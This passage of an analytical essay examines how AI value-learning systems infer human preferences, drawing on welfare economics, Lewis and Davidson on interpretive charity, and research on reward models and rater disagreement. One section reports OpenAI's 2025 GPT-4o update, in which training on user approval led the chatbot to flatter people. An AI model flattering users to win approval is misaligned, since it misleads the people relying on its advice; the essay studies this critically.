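The analyst also has to separate the frame from the options. If every circumstance counted as part of an option, each option would occur in only one decision, and no choice could guide any other. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the option, whereas the time at which the person chooses is part of how the choice is made and belongs to the frame.

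The mug is hard to classify with this test. Bernheim and Rangel give labelling an option as the status quo as an example of a frame, which suggests that owning the mug is one too. But if a friend sold the mug for her, she would still lose something she owned. If losing it hurts, the hurt is part of what happens to her, whoever made the decision. On that view, an owner and a chooser face different options, and the two valuations don't conflict. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line between frames and options in different places, and say that their method works wherever it falls. It does, but its answers about the same mug will differ depending on where the analyst draws the line.

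### Leaving choices out

Where the criterion gives no answer, an analyst can often get one by leaving some choices out, because the fewer choices there are, the easier it is for one option never to be chosen over another. Before leaving a choice out, Bernheim and Rangel want evidence that the person misunderstood what she was choosing between. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left and step into traffic coming from the right, a choice that doesn't show what they wanted.

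Their treatment of addiction is bolder. Drawing on neuroscience, they argue that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards when the user meets cues associated with the drug. They would set aside choices made near such cues and rely on others, such as commitments the user makes in advance. The smoker's full record doesn't rank either smoking or abstaining above the other, because she does both. If she always refuses cigarettes when no cues are present, and the designer deletes the evenings when cues are present, abstaining ranks higher.

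If the cues make the smoker expect more from a cigarette than she gets, disregarding her choice to smoke corrects for a false belief, like telling the man that his bottle contains petrol. But this argument covers only faulty forecasts. A smoker who gets exactly the pleasure she expected, and regrets it the next morning, hasn't misjudged her options. To disregard her evening choices, the designer must favour her morning view for some other reason.

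Bernheim and Rangel discuss a conflict of this kind, in which someone's choice on the day differs from the one she would have made the day before. We could trust the earlier choice because she would have made it away from temptation, or the later one because people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. They conclude that her choices alone can't settle which one to trust, and they prefer to keep both and accept the ambiguity.

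She can't settle it herself by saying which choice should count. Bernheim and Rangel point out that she would have to say so the day before or earlier, and the dispute is about whether to trust choices made in advance. We could ask her whether to trust that answer, but her reply would be another choice, and we could keep asking the same question about each reply without end.

### Weak assumptions and usable answers

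The difficulty is partly logical. A designer's assumptions leave several possible interpretations of a person, and the machine has a clear recommendation only where all of them lead to the same one. Weakening the assumptions adds interpretations and removes none, so the machine can lose clear recommendations but cannot gain any.

How much Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leaves undecided depends on how consistent a person's choices are. They prove that when the choices are almost consistent, the criterion gives nearly the same results as ordinary welfare economics. If the two values of the mug were $5.00 and $5.20, the criterion would leave only offers between those amounts undecided. It leaves the most undecided where a person's choices conflict most, and such conflicts led designers to look for a theory of error.

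The criterion can even fail to identify mistakes that nobody disputes. A customer might buy the more expensive of two otherwise identical electricity contracts when the tariffs are complicated, and the cheaper one when they are simple. Since she has chosen each when the other was available, neither ranks higher until the analyst excludes the choice she made under complicated tariffs. Few people would object to that exclusion, but the designer is then relying on an assumption that is widely accepted rather than logically weak.

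Economists who study incomplete preferences describe the same choice. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show that such preferences place a person's well-being within an interval instead of at a single value. They write that any method that turns intervals into a complete ranking "must resolve incomparability in a substantive way". An assistant that picks $5.12, the midpoint of the mug figures, resolves it by giving each frame equal weight.

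Kolmar (2026) argues in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics* that no theory that infers welfare from choices can be both neutral and definite enough to rank anyone's welfare. He identifies five ways in which behaviour fails to determine welfare. They include how the analyst divides up the options (as the nine brands of cigarettes illustrate), the rule by which people choose, and the relation between preferences and experience. He adds that people may never have experienced some of their options. A woman who has smoked since fifteen may not know what an evening without cravings is like. Kolmar thinks an analyst can deal with these problems only by taking a view on what people ought to care about.

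Kolmar draws a further conclusion, which he calls the collapse thesis. Economists who infer welfare from choices regard themselves as subjectivists, meaning they think what is good for a person depends on her own attitudes. He argues that they are objectivists in practice, because their supporting assumptions include claims about what is good for a person whatever her attitudes are.

The smoker and mug examples both fit the conflict between neutrality and definiteness. The collapse thesis, though, seems too sweeping. A designer is following a person's attitudes when he treats the nine brands as one option because the woman can't tell them apart and doesn't care which she gets, and when he corrects the shopper's addition. Kolmar's thesis is more plausible where a person has no relevant attitudes or has conflicting ones. A designer who decides that the smoker's mornings matter more than her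 evenings can't appeal to her attitudes, because they conflict, so he has to bring in an outside standard.

### Correcting nobody

These difficulties might lead someone to decide that a machine should never correct anyone. An article on the LSE blog site recommends a milder policy, that economists should not treat inconsistent choices as mistakes without specific grounds, such as a false belief. An economist can follow either policy by declining to say what is better for a person, but an assistant often can't decline.

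Suppose somebody offers $5 for the mug while its owner is away and her assistant has to respond. If the assistant does nothing, she keeps the mug, which is right only if the owner's valuation should count. It could instead do whatever she would choose in her current frame, but then anyone who controls the frame can influence the result. A shop could lend people mugs on a free trial, then sell them for $7 to customers who would have refused to pay $4 at the counter.

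Refusing to correct people also favours their mistakes over their aims. The shopper wanted to pay what she owed. A machine that silently lets her overpay by £10 avoids responsibility for the loss but doesn't respect that wish.

This policy still differs from a theory of error in an important way. A designer who never corrects anyone takes a position only on who should decide about tobacco or fasting, and atheists and believers could both accept that position. Bernheim and Rangel call the principle behind their criterion "libertarian". Lecouteux and Mitrouchev list a closely related principle, normative individualism, as a value, even though they consider it arguably the most desirable one for economists to keep.

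Bernheim and Rangel don't apply their principle to everyone. They accept that the choices of young children and people with dementia may be too unreliable to show what is good for them, and suggest using the choices of otherwise similar people whose decision-making works properly. If an elderly man with dementia refuses his lunch, his carers would ask what a similar man without dementia would do, and they would have to decide whether that man shares his religion and is fasting.

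## Does it help that the assumptions are widely shared?

Carers can tell without a theory of preference that a man with dementia is hungry, or that he has put his shoes on the wrong feet by mistake. People read one another's wants all day and mostly agree about them. So a designer could use the assumptions that everyone already uses, instead of trying to assume as little as possible. These assumptions would be numerous and detailed, but the designer would be imposing nothing of his own because everyone shares them.

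Armstrong and Mindermann give this reply some support. Their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, since we too have only what other people do and say to go on. Yet people routinely judge each other's preferences and irrationality, and their judgments often correlate. Since neither behaviour nor simplicity determines those judgments, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. But this shows only that people who agree share assumptions, and judgments can correlate while differing a good deal, so the strength of the reply depends on how widely and how closely people agree.

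### Recognising clickbait

Armstrong has developed the reply using the example of a company, such as Facebook, that wants less clickbait in its feeds. Its programmers pick some examples of clickbait, look at how people engage with them, and train a neural network to find other posts that attract the same kind of engagement. They label the clear cases among the posts it finds, retrain it several times and audit the results. They also inspect the network's internal workings for errors; another network, for example, had learned to recognise dumbbells partly by detecting human arms. Armstrong thinks the method could well work.

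At every stage, the programmers rely on their own ability to recognise clickbait. They could find photographs of dogs in much the same way, but "dog" has a fairly objective definition for them to approximate. Clickbait is roughly whatever a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. The company can count clicks, but it has to assume something about when people click by mistake to work out what they ultimately want to see.

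The programmers use their own assumptions, and Armstrong considers this largely legitimate. Because humans evolved together, they make very similar assumptions about other people's minds and their own, so users will often agree with the programmers' judgments, even about the users themselves. Armstrong thinks there may be no other way to do it until somebody solves the general problem, and that there is certainly no other easy way.

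His standard of comparison is easy to meet, though. He describes humans as essentially all the same compared with random agents that use random assumptions to interpret one another. Any two people would meet that standard, even an atheist and a man who fasts until he is ill. High rates of agreement can also mislead. Suppose two programmers judge 1,000 clicks, of which 950 are clear, such as a thumb slipping on a phone, and 50 are hard. If they agree on all the clear ones and half of the hard ones, they agree on 97.5 per cent of the clicks. But they would be expected to agree on half of the hard ones if they decided those by tossing coins, so the figure gives no reason to think that they share any assumption about the hard cases.

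Armstrong warns that the assumptions may work badly in new situations. The concept "dog" has unclear boundaries, and he expects "human preferences" to be worse, because our ways of judging preferences are a series of evolutionary improvisations and don't correspond to any single natural thing. Suppose the company trains its detector on news headlines and then applies it to serial fiction in which every chapter ends on a cliffhanger. Readers click on the next chapter at two in the morning, and many are glad they did. The programmers have to decide whether suspense is a pleasure or a trick, and their agreement about headlines doesn't settle this. Armstrong expects designers to keep adding assumptions to fix such failures.

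Armstrong also warns that programmers and users sometimes make different assumptions. A programmer who thinks horoscopes are a waste of time may label them as clickbait, although one of the users reads hers every morning and would miss it. The programmer may even think of this as debugging, because the detector "failed" to catch an obvious example. Armstrong believes programmers are more likely to notice such differences if they realise they are making assumptions.

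### Lovers of the good

The idea that we understand other people by reading our own standards into them is older than value learning. It was central to the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of interpretation, and Russell traces his point about Kasparov to Davidson. Davidson held that to make sense of a stranger, we should look for a theory on which the stranger is consistent, believes truths and loves the good, "all by our own lights, it goes without saying".

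Lewis (1974) quotes this remark in *Radical interpretation* and develops the idea, which philosophers call the principle of charity. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including how he would behave in circumstances that never arise, and asks what would make it true that Karl has particular beliefs and desires. According to the principle, we should represent Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to, by which Lewis means what he ought to in our opinion. Lewis expects somebody to complain that this is only our opinion, and answers: "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

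This is a good answer when we know nothing about Karl's mind. It is weaker once we know something about his standards, because we could then use those instead. A doctor who doesn't believe in God can still work out which treatments a Jehovah's Witness would consider a mistake.

Lewis suggests attributing to Karl roughly our basic values and roughly our way of learning from evidence. This doesn't make Karl a copy of us, because his different experience can account for the differences between us. Suppose Karl avoids baths because his parents taught him that they cause fever. A charitable interpreter concludes that he wants to stay well, as we do, and has picked up a false belief that we would have picked up in his place, rather than that he likes being dirty. But Lewis allows that upbringing can change basic values too, so Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

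In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis shows what can go wrong without charity, even if we assume that a person is perfectly rational. He describes her by two functions, C, which assigns a probability to each possible world, and V, which assigns a number to how desirable that world would be. An interpretation fits if she always does whatever has the highest expected value under C and V. For a group of possible worlds that are alike in everything she observes and does, her behaviour depends on the group's total probability and its probability-weighted average value. If two worlds in the group swap both their probabilities and their values, the total and the average stay the same, so the new interpretation fits as well as the old one.

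For example, a woman sends money to a charity abroad and never sees what happens to it. On the ordinary reading, she is 90 per cent sure that it feeds children, which she values at 10, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it poisons them, which she values at −10. The expected value of sending it is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

On the perverse reading, she is 90 per cent sure that the money poisons children, and she values poisoning them at 10 and feeding them at −10. The expected value is again 8, so she sends the money on either reading. Letters of thanks from the charity wouldn't settle which reading is right, because the charity could send the same letters whatever it did with the money. Her own explanation would also fit both readings. She reasons flawlessly on both, unlike the smoker, who chose whatever she liked least on the sign-reversed account.

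Charity rules out the perverse reading by adding presumptions about what people are apt to believe and want. Lewis would have us attribute to people a basic desire for long life, rather than a desire for long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life lasting an even number of weeks. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* quotes Lewis's later remark that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". Lewis accepts that unusual evidence could overturn these presumptions.

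### Understanding people or projecting onto them

Davidson thought we couldn't understand anyone without charity. If so, it would be odd to accuse a designer who uses it of imposing his values. As Lillehammer explains in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Davidson reasoned that two people can disagree about something only if they share a concept of it, and that they share the concept only if they agree about a good deal else. Two people who agreed about nothing to do with pain couldn't argue over whether an operation was worth the pain, because they wouldn't be talking about the same thing.

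McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that we need charity to attribute beliefs. He argues that if interpretation were inherently charitable, the traditional doubts about whether there is an external world, or whether other people have minds, couldn't arise, which he thinks is absurd. A similar objection applies to wants, since we can understand a torturer who enjoys his work without sharing his enjoyment. Davidson could reply that we understand the torturer only because most of his other wants, such as for food, sleep and company, are familiar. That seems right, but then charity doesn't guarantee agreement about any particular value, including the one in dispute.

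Lewis defends charity by appealing to what words mean. Elliott explains that charity belongs to folk psychology, the theory people use to explain and predict one another, and that words like "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from that theory. Few people could write the theory down, just as few could write down the grammar of their language. On this view, a designer who assumes that Karl has no basic craving for mud is using "desire" as everybody does. Russell defended minimal rationality in a similar way. Both defences cover only what anyone who understands the words has to accept.

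Elliott compares the role of charity to choosing a temperature scale. The facts about which things are hotter than others don't determine where zero is or how large a degree should be, so we settle those separately. In the same way, charity mostly breaks ties between interpretations that fit equally well. But the choice of temperature scale has no important consequences as long as everyone knows which one is used. In the charity example, how the designer breaks the tie determines whether an assistant helps the woman feed children or poison them. Everyone would want the designer to break it in the ordinary way, but doing so still makes a substantive assumption about the woman's values, based on the standards of the people interpreting her.

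For the most basic wants, then, charity may be both a condition of understanding people and a projection of our standards onto them. Davidson expected charity to reach further, and predicted that people who understood one another and were right about all the non-evaluative facts would agree on their basic values. Lillehammer accepts Davidson's theory of interpretation for the sake of argument, but thinks it supports this prediction only for a narrow range of values, most plausibly consistency and the pursuit of one's aims by suitable means. Davidson himself considered questions of fairness, justice and social welfare remote from what interpretation requires. As Lillehammer points out, communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, but that helps little unless their disagreement about it can be resolved.

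One of his reasons is that people who agree on the criteria for a word may still have to make value judgments to apply them. If we agree that whether to pay someone a compliment depends on whether it will do him good, we still need a view of what is good for him. Another is that some conflicts between values have more than one coherent solution. There may also be several reasonable ways to extend a concept to an unusual case, and there may be no determinate answer about which to choose. This makes Armstrong's warning about new situations more serious, because when programmers have to classify cliffhangers, there may be no right answer for them to find until somebody decides.

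Charity rules out some accounts of the smoker, such as that she cares only about stamps. But wanting a cigarette and wanting to be healthy are both ordinary desires, so a presumption against bizarre desires doesn't help decide which of the two her assistant should serve.

### Evidence of disagreement

Armstrong and Mindermann take people's agreement as evidence that they share assumptions, but they also list evidence that people disagree, some of it from comparisons between cultures. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour and found systematic differences. She connected these with contrasting cultural ideas of what a person is, rather than with differences in experience, information or thinking ability. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite 2001 work by Richard Nisbett and colleagues as evidence that basic intuitions about rationality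 vary between cultures.

Groups that agree about which actions are mistakes may still explain actions differently, and this matters because a value learner's planner is an explanation of how wants lead to actions. Suppose a man leaves a well-paid job to live near his parents. An observer who explains this by his character will infer that he doesn't care much about money, while one who explains it by what sons owe their parents may infer that he badly wanted to keep the job. The two observers would give him different reward functions, even if neither thought he had made a mistake.

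People within a single culture disagree too. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais gambles, over which Savage had corrected himself, and found that people disagreed about which choices were rational. If people shared a detailed standard of rationality, we would expect them to agree here, because the gambles don't involve religion or family duty and the odds are given.

Slovic and Tversky then argued for one of the answers, and participants sometimes changed their minds and contradicted their earlier assessments. They may have recognised a mistake by their own standards, as the shopper does when she sees the correct total, or they may have deferred to whoever argued with them. One could test this by arguing for the opposite answer with other participants. If both arguments persuaded people at the same rate, what people accept after reflection would depend on which argument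 they had heard, and a designer who appealed to their considered view would be choosing that argument for them.

Even when observers agree that someone has made a mistake, that person may disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases. Suppose a man's friends all think he is overconfident about his new restaurant. He denies it because he thinks that restaurants succeed only when their owners ignore the odds, so his friends are judging him by a standard he doesn't hold, even though they all agree on it.

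### What follows from agreement

An assumption can be a value judgment even if everyone shares it. Nearly everyone thinks that, other things being equal, a long life is better than a short one, but a designer who builds this into a machine is still building in a value judgment. Its popularity means only that few people will object. Popularity may also make the judgment harder to notice, since programmers who all hold it will never argue about it.

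Agreement alone also doesn't show that an assumption is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that researchers discovered many cognitive biases only recently. Before that, a designer who relied on what everyone assumed about human error would have left those biases out. If hearing a random number led a buyer to offer more for a bottle of wine, the designer's system might have inferred that she really liked the wine.

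Even if evolution favored people who read others well, that can't explain why our shared assumptions would be correct. The advantage would have come from predicting what others would do, and rival decompositions of the same policy make the same predictions. Armstrong's point about evolution suggests a better argument for trusting these assumptions. If people inherited similar wants along with similar assumptions about wants, then someone who uses herself as a model of other people will often be right about them, provided she is right about her own wants. This argument is strongest for wants that vary little, such as avoiding pain, and weaker where upbringing shapes what people value, as with raw eel or fasting.

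Agreement shows that an assumption isn't the designer's alone. If the programmers and users regard an accidental tap as a mistake, a system that ignores the tap applies the users' judgment as much as the programmers'. This answers the complaint that designers impose their own values, at least for assumptions that people actually share.

Wide agreement with an assumption helps only if it includes the person whose choice the system corrects. Suppose that 990 of an assistant's 1,000 users think it is a mistake to fast until you are ill, and the other 10 disagree and sometimes do it. The designer can truthfully say that 99 per cent of users share the assumption. But the 990 never fast for that long, so the assumption affects only how the assistant treats the 10 who reject it.

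### Agreement for different reasons

People who don't share assumptions may still accept the same rule. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein proposes a "working presumption" for regulators that outsiders should treat each person as the best judge of what will promote her own well-being, as long as she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. He hopes people can reach an "incompletely theorized agreement" on it, accepting the principle even if they disagree or are unsure about the deeper questions behind it.

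The main deeper question here is what welfare consists of. Someone who thinks welfare is getting what you want can accept the presumption because informed, unbiased choices are good evidence of what people want. Someone who thinks it is pleasant experience can accept the presumption because people usually know what they enjoy better than officials do. Someone who thinks that some things are good for people whether they want them or not can accept it too, if they believe that good lives are so varied that outsiders would often choose badly. Sunstein doubts that any of these theories is right as it stands. He describes a professional tennis player who doesn't find tennis much fun but wants to see how good she can get, and he thinks a theory based on enjoyment misses what she cares about.

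A designer who adopted the presumption wouldn't need to choose between these theories, and users could accept it whichever theory they held. Sunstein doesn't claim that this makes the presumption neutral, and he writes that its justifications "cannot avoid taking some kind of philosophical stand".

People who accept the presumption can still disagree about when someone is adequately informed or sufficiently free of bias. One of Sunstein's examples is Sarah Masters, who buys a car and turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear-view camera. One supporter of the presumption may think she is too optimistic about her driving, while another thinks she would rather have the $75. Sunstein suggests finding out what people choose when they are well informed, choose actively, pay attention to everything relevant, and are free of biases such as present bias (giving too much weight to immediate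 rewards). If experiments showed that buyers who knew exactly how many accidents the camera prevented still turned it down, it would be harder to call Masters's choice a mistake.

Another way to limit disagreement would be to correct people's means but never their ends. Douglas Bernheim has defended a distinction of this kind. His example is Norma, who wants an apple but picks the wrong box and gets a pear. Correcting her choice of box would respect her preference for apples. Sunstein objects that the apple may be a means too. Norma may want it for a good snack, and she may want the snack for a good afternoon or a good life. If we describe her end as a good life, almost everything she does is a means, and an outsider could correct nearly all of it while claiming to respect her ends. People can readily agree to respect each other's ends if nobody has said how broadly to describe them.

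Supporters of the working presumption would also disagree about the smoker. When people's other choices reflect present bias, Sunstein recommends going by their long-run choices, based on a realistic understanding of the facts. A designer who treats the smoker's evening cigarettes as present bias will follow the smoker's morning wish to stop. Bernheim and Rangel, considering a similar conflict, preferred to keep both choices. Someone who agreed with them could accept the presumption and still deny that the smoker is biased in the evenings.

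Sunstein also allows outsiders to override some choices that are informed and free of bias. He means choices that lead to early death or serious illness and don't give people nearly enough in return on any plausible account of welfare. He wants regulators to be very cautious about this, because he thinks there are many kinds of good life. The believer who fasts until he is ill will reply that he gets God's favour in return, which he considers more than enough. An atheist designer who accepts the presumption would then have to decide whether the believer's account of welfare is plausible.

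## Whose values enter

No single person decides what counts as a mistake in a commercial AI system. The objection's fourth premise is that the designer does. For a chatbot trained on human feedback, the designer could be the researcher who picks the statistical model, the company that writes the guidelines, the raters who apply them, the users whose clicks count as ratings, or the scholars whose idea of rationality everyone else has adopted.

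Some values get into such a system because a designer holds them, as when the programmer who thinks horoscopes are a waste of time labels them clickbait. Designers can also select values that belong to somebody else, as Horter and colleagues did when they adopted an answer key that counts sunk-cost reasoning as a fallacy. Other values get in as side effects of unrelated decisions, without anybody choosing them. In chatbots, the selected and unchosen values seem to matter at least as much as the designers' own, though people who complain that designers impose their values usually mean cases like the horoscopes.

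### OpenAI and the flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday night staff were changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. OpenAI published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) three days later.

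OpenAI trains its chat models on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

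The weight given to one signal can decide which answer a system prefers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4w. The candid answer wins when w is below 0.375, and the flattering one wins above that. Moving w from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore changes how far the system disregards people's liking for flattery, though the engineer who does it may think of it as tuning.

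Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and tracked their clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it. The company's standard behaviour tests also looked good, though none measured flattery. But some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether the unease of a few staff members was reason enough to hold back an update that users approved of, and it released the update. It later described this as "the wrong call" and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

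In that sentence OpenAI accepts the role that the fourth premise gives to designers, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the users' approval. Imagine a woman who shows ChatGPT her business plan, reads that it is brilliant and clicks the thumbs-up. If she clicked because she believed the praise, and the plan is poor, she acted on a false belief and would take the click back once she found out, so OpenAI could disregard it by her own standard. If she knew the praise was inflated and enjoyed it anyway, she made no such mistake, but OpenAI receives the same click.

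OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help the woman who believed the praise, provided that she eventually learns the truth and says so. But suppose she enjoys the praise today and wishes next month that she had heard harder advice. Going by next month's view is like favoring what the smoker wants in the morning over what she wants in the evening. Most of us would probably do the same, but it is a value judgment if she hasn't settled the matter herself.

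In its second account, OpenAI also gave reasons other than what users want. It said that the update had sometimes fuelled anger and urged people into impulsive actions, mentioned risks to mental health, and wrote of aligning its models with "people's welfare". An angry man may want a chatbot that agrees with him, and may still be glad of it a year later. A company that declines to provide one is acting on a view about what is good for him or for the people he is angry with. Few people will object to that view, but OpenAI didn't learn it from user feedback.

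Only a small number of users had tried the model before its release. Feedback from the much larger number who used it that weekend helped change OpenAI's mind, so it would be unfair to say the company simply overruled its users. Neither account includes the number of people who complained, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reversal came from users and how much from staff.

A tester who objected to the flattery could have been applying OpenAI's policy, expressing her own taste, or both. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI had decided before the update that people's enjoyment of flattery shouldn't govern the model. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who have absorbed the Model Spec, though it adds that their work involves "judgment and taste".

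### The question that raters answer

Paid raters usually judge a model's answers long before the public does, and someone at the company writes the question they are asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the wording of the question can change the result even when it logically shouldn't. They invented four sets of rules, for dress, school meals, dogs in flats and an online forum, and each set banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

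Some participants looked at an image or a short text without seeing the rule and reported whether it had each feature the rule bans. The researchers counted a violation if a participant reported any of these features. Other participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their verdict. Since an item breaks the rule exactly when it has a banned feature, both procedures should yield the same number of violations.

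The people who only described the items gave answers that amounted to violations more often. The researchers used 2,000 items for each rule, and 20 people judged each item under each procedure. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was higher among the describers by less than 8 percentage points for clothes and forum comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 38 per cent of all the meals and for 63 per cent of those the describers disagreed about. Telling the describers that the clothes were for an office or school, or that the meals ought to be wholesome, didn't remove the difference.

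Models trained on the descriptions found violations where people who were asked for a verdict did not. Training on descriptions reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40 per cent noise to the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people giving a verdict allow the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm somebody, whereas a wrong description is only a factual error.

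A designer who wants raters to help identify human error has to choose between asking whether a random number influenced what a buyer offered for a bottle of wine and asking whether the buyer made a mistake that the system should correct. Balagopalan and colleagues studied rule-breaking, not errors of choice, so we can't be sure the same pattern would appear. If it did, a designer who asked the first, descriptive question would build a system that overruled people more often than the raters themselves would.

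The method of Horter and colleagues goes from a description to a value judgment in the same way. It gives less weight to ratings that a language model flags as possibly biased, without anyone asking whether a rater who shows the bias should count for less.

The raters in such a project supply thousands of judgments, which reflect their own values. But whoever wrote the question decided what the raters would judge, perhaps thinking of this only as survey design.

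### Who the raters are

Outsiders know little about the people who rate answers for the largest companies. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis which found that the makers of major models almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds or training after 2022. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes a similar lack of information about most of the datasets used to train reward models. Researchers who want to know whether the choice of raters matters therefore have to recruit their own.

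In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers on gender-related topics for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. People who saw the same answer gave different ratings about 85 per cent of the time. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did.

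The team then trained chatbots on ratings from one group at a time. Across seven models, those trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, and those trained on liberals' ratings produced more emotionally aware answers than those trained on conservatives'. The differences were about 3 and 5 percentage points, respectively. So a company that recruits different raters will get a slightly different chatbot, even if it has no opinion about gender or politics and chose the raters only because they were available.

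People within each group also disagreed a good deal, so it would be misleading to speak of "women's values" or "conservative values" as if each group had one set. The team used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the finished chatbots. Its scores matched those of human experts 85 per cent of the time, but conservatives and liberals disagree about what emotional awareness looks like. The finding that the chatbots trained by liberals had more of it therefore depends on the scoring model's standard, which may be closer to the liberals'.

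Ali and colleagues also varied how they handled disagreement among raters. Suppose three people rate an answer's toxicity on a five-point scale and give it 2, 2 and 5. A majority vote records a 2, so the 5 has no effect, while averaging gives 3. Training on averages reduced toxicity by 0.229 on their measure, against 0.158 for majority votes. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by just 0.039. Keeping every separate rating did best, at 0.242, but that method also provides more training examples. Extra examples can't explain why averaging beat majority voting, because both leave one rating per answer.

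An engineer who takes a majority vote may well think of it as cleaning the data. In doing so, the engineer assumes that the dissenter made a mistake, or at least that her view isn't worth recording, and can assume this without having any view about toxicity.

### How a crowd becomes one person

Researchers next fit a reward model to the ratings. When raters compare pairs of answers, researchers usually use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which is the noisy-rationality formula for two options. It describes a single chooser who sometimes makes mistakes. If 80 per cent of raters prefer one answer and the rest prefer the other, the formula scores the popular answer 1.39 higher, the same lead it gave smoking for the woman who smokes on 80 per cent of evenings.

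Each of those raters may be perfectly consistent. But the formula cannot represent disagreement between people, so it treats the minority's preferences as the errors of one imaginary person who mostly agrees with the majority. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user. The company gets this theory of error from statisticians who worked long before chatbots existed, and whoever installs the standard software accepts it, often without knowing they had a choice.

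Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the imaginary user will prefer. They call anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input "hidden context". This includes a rater's income and politics as well as her moods and lapses, so their theory covers disagreement and error together. They prove that if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up and the data are unlimited, the reward model will rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins, on average, against the others.

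The Borda count can give surprising results. Suppose people ask a chatbot about their business plans, and raters compare a flattering answer, a mildly critical one and a blunt one. Sixty per cent of raters like flattery best, then mild criticism, then bluntness. The other 40 per cent prefer mild criticism, then bluntness, then flattery. The scores are:

flattering: (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6
mild: (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7
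blunt: (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2

The reward model gives mild criticism the highest score, although most raters prefer flattery to it. Without the blunt answer, flattery would have won by 60 per cent to 40. The blunt answer has no chance of winning, but including it raises the mild answer's score, because the mild answer beats it in comparisons. A language model often writes the answers that raters compare, so a blunt one may be included only by chance. In that case, nobody has decided whether the chatbot should flatter people, but the outcome still depends on a feature of the training process that somebody could have changed.

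Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have a reason to misreport what they think. If the people who like flattery pretend to like mild criticism least, the score for mild criticism falls to 0.4 and flattery wins with 0.6. A designer who takes ratings at face value assumes that raters report their preferences honestly.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Some students would benefit from hearing about Pell Grants, which are for people with low incomes, but most of the company's customers are well off and would rather read about something else. If the information is worth 20 to a poorer student and −1 to a richer one, and 80 per cent of customers are richer, its average value is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. The chatbot should therefore mention the grants if its purpose is to benefit customers on average. But 80 per cent of the ratings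 go against mentioning them, so the chatbot learns not to.

Nobody at that company has to believe that poorer students matter less. Staff asked customers what they wanted, which seems the opposite of imposing values. The standard formula they used records how many people prefer something but not how strongly each of them does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from such comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

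As a partial remedy, they also propose having the reward model estimate a range of values for each answer. They tested this on ratings in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected that the combined ratings mixed different standards, without being given that information. The team then gave low scores to answers with a wide range. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the reward model preferred a harmful answer in 13 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent under the standard method. This is useful, but a wide range doesn't show whether raters disagree or some made mistakes, and choosing to favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes is also a value judgement.

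Gölz and colleagues ask how badly the imaginary user can represent the real ones. They assume that every person follows the noisy-rationality formula, each with her own utilities but all with the same reliability β. If each person supplies one comparison, they show that there are populations for which any method whatever will fall short of the best possible average by a factor of at least

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

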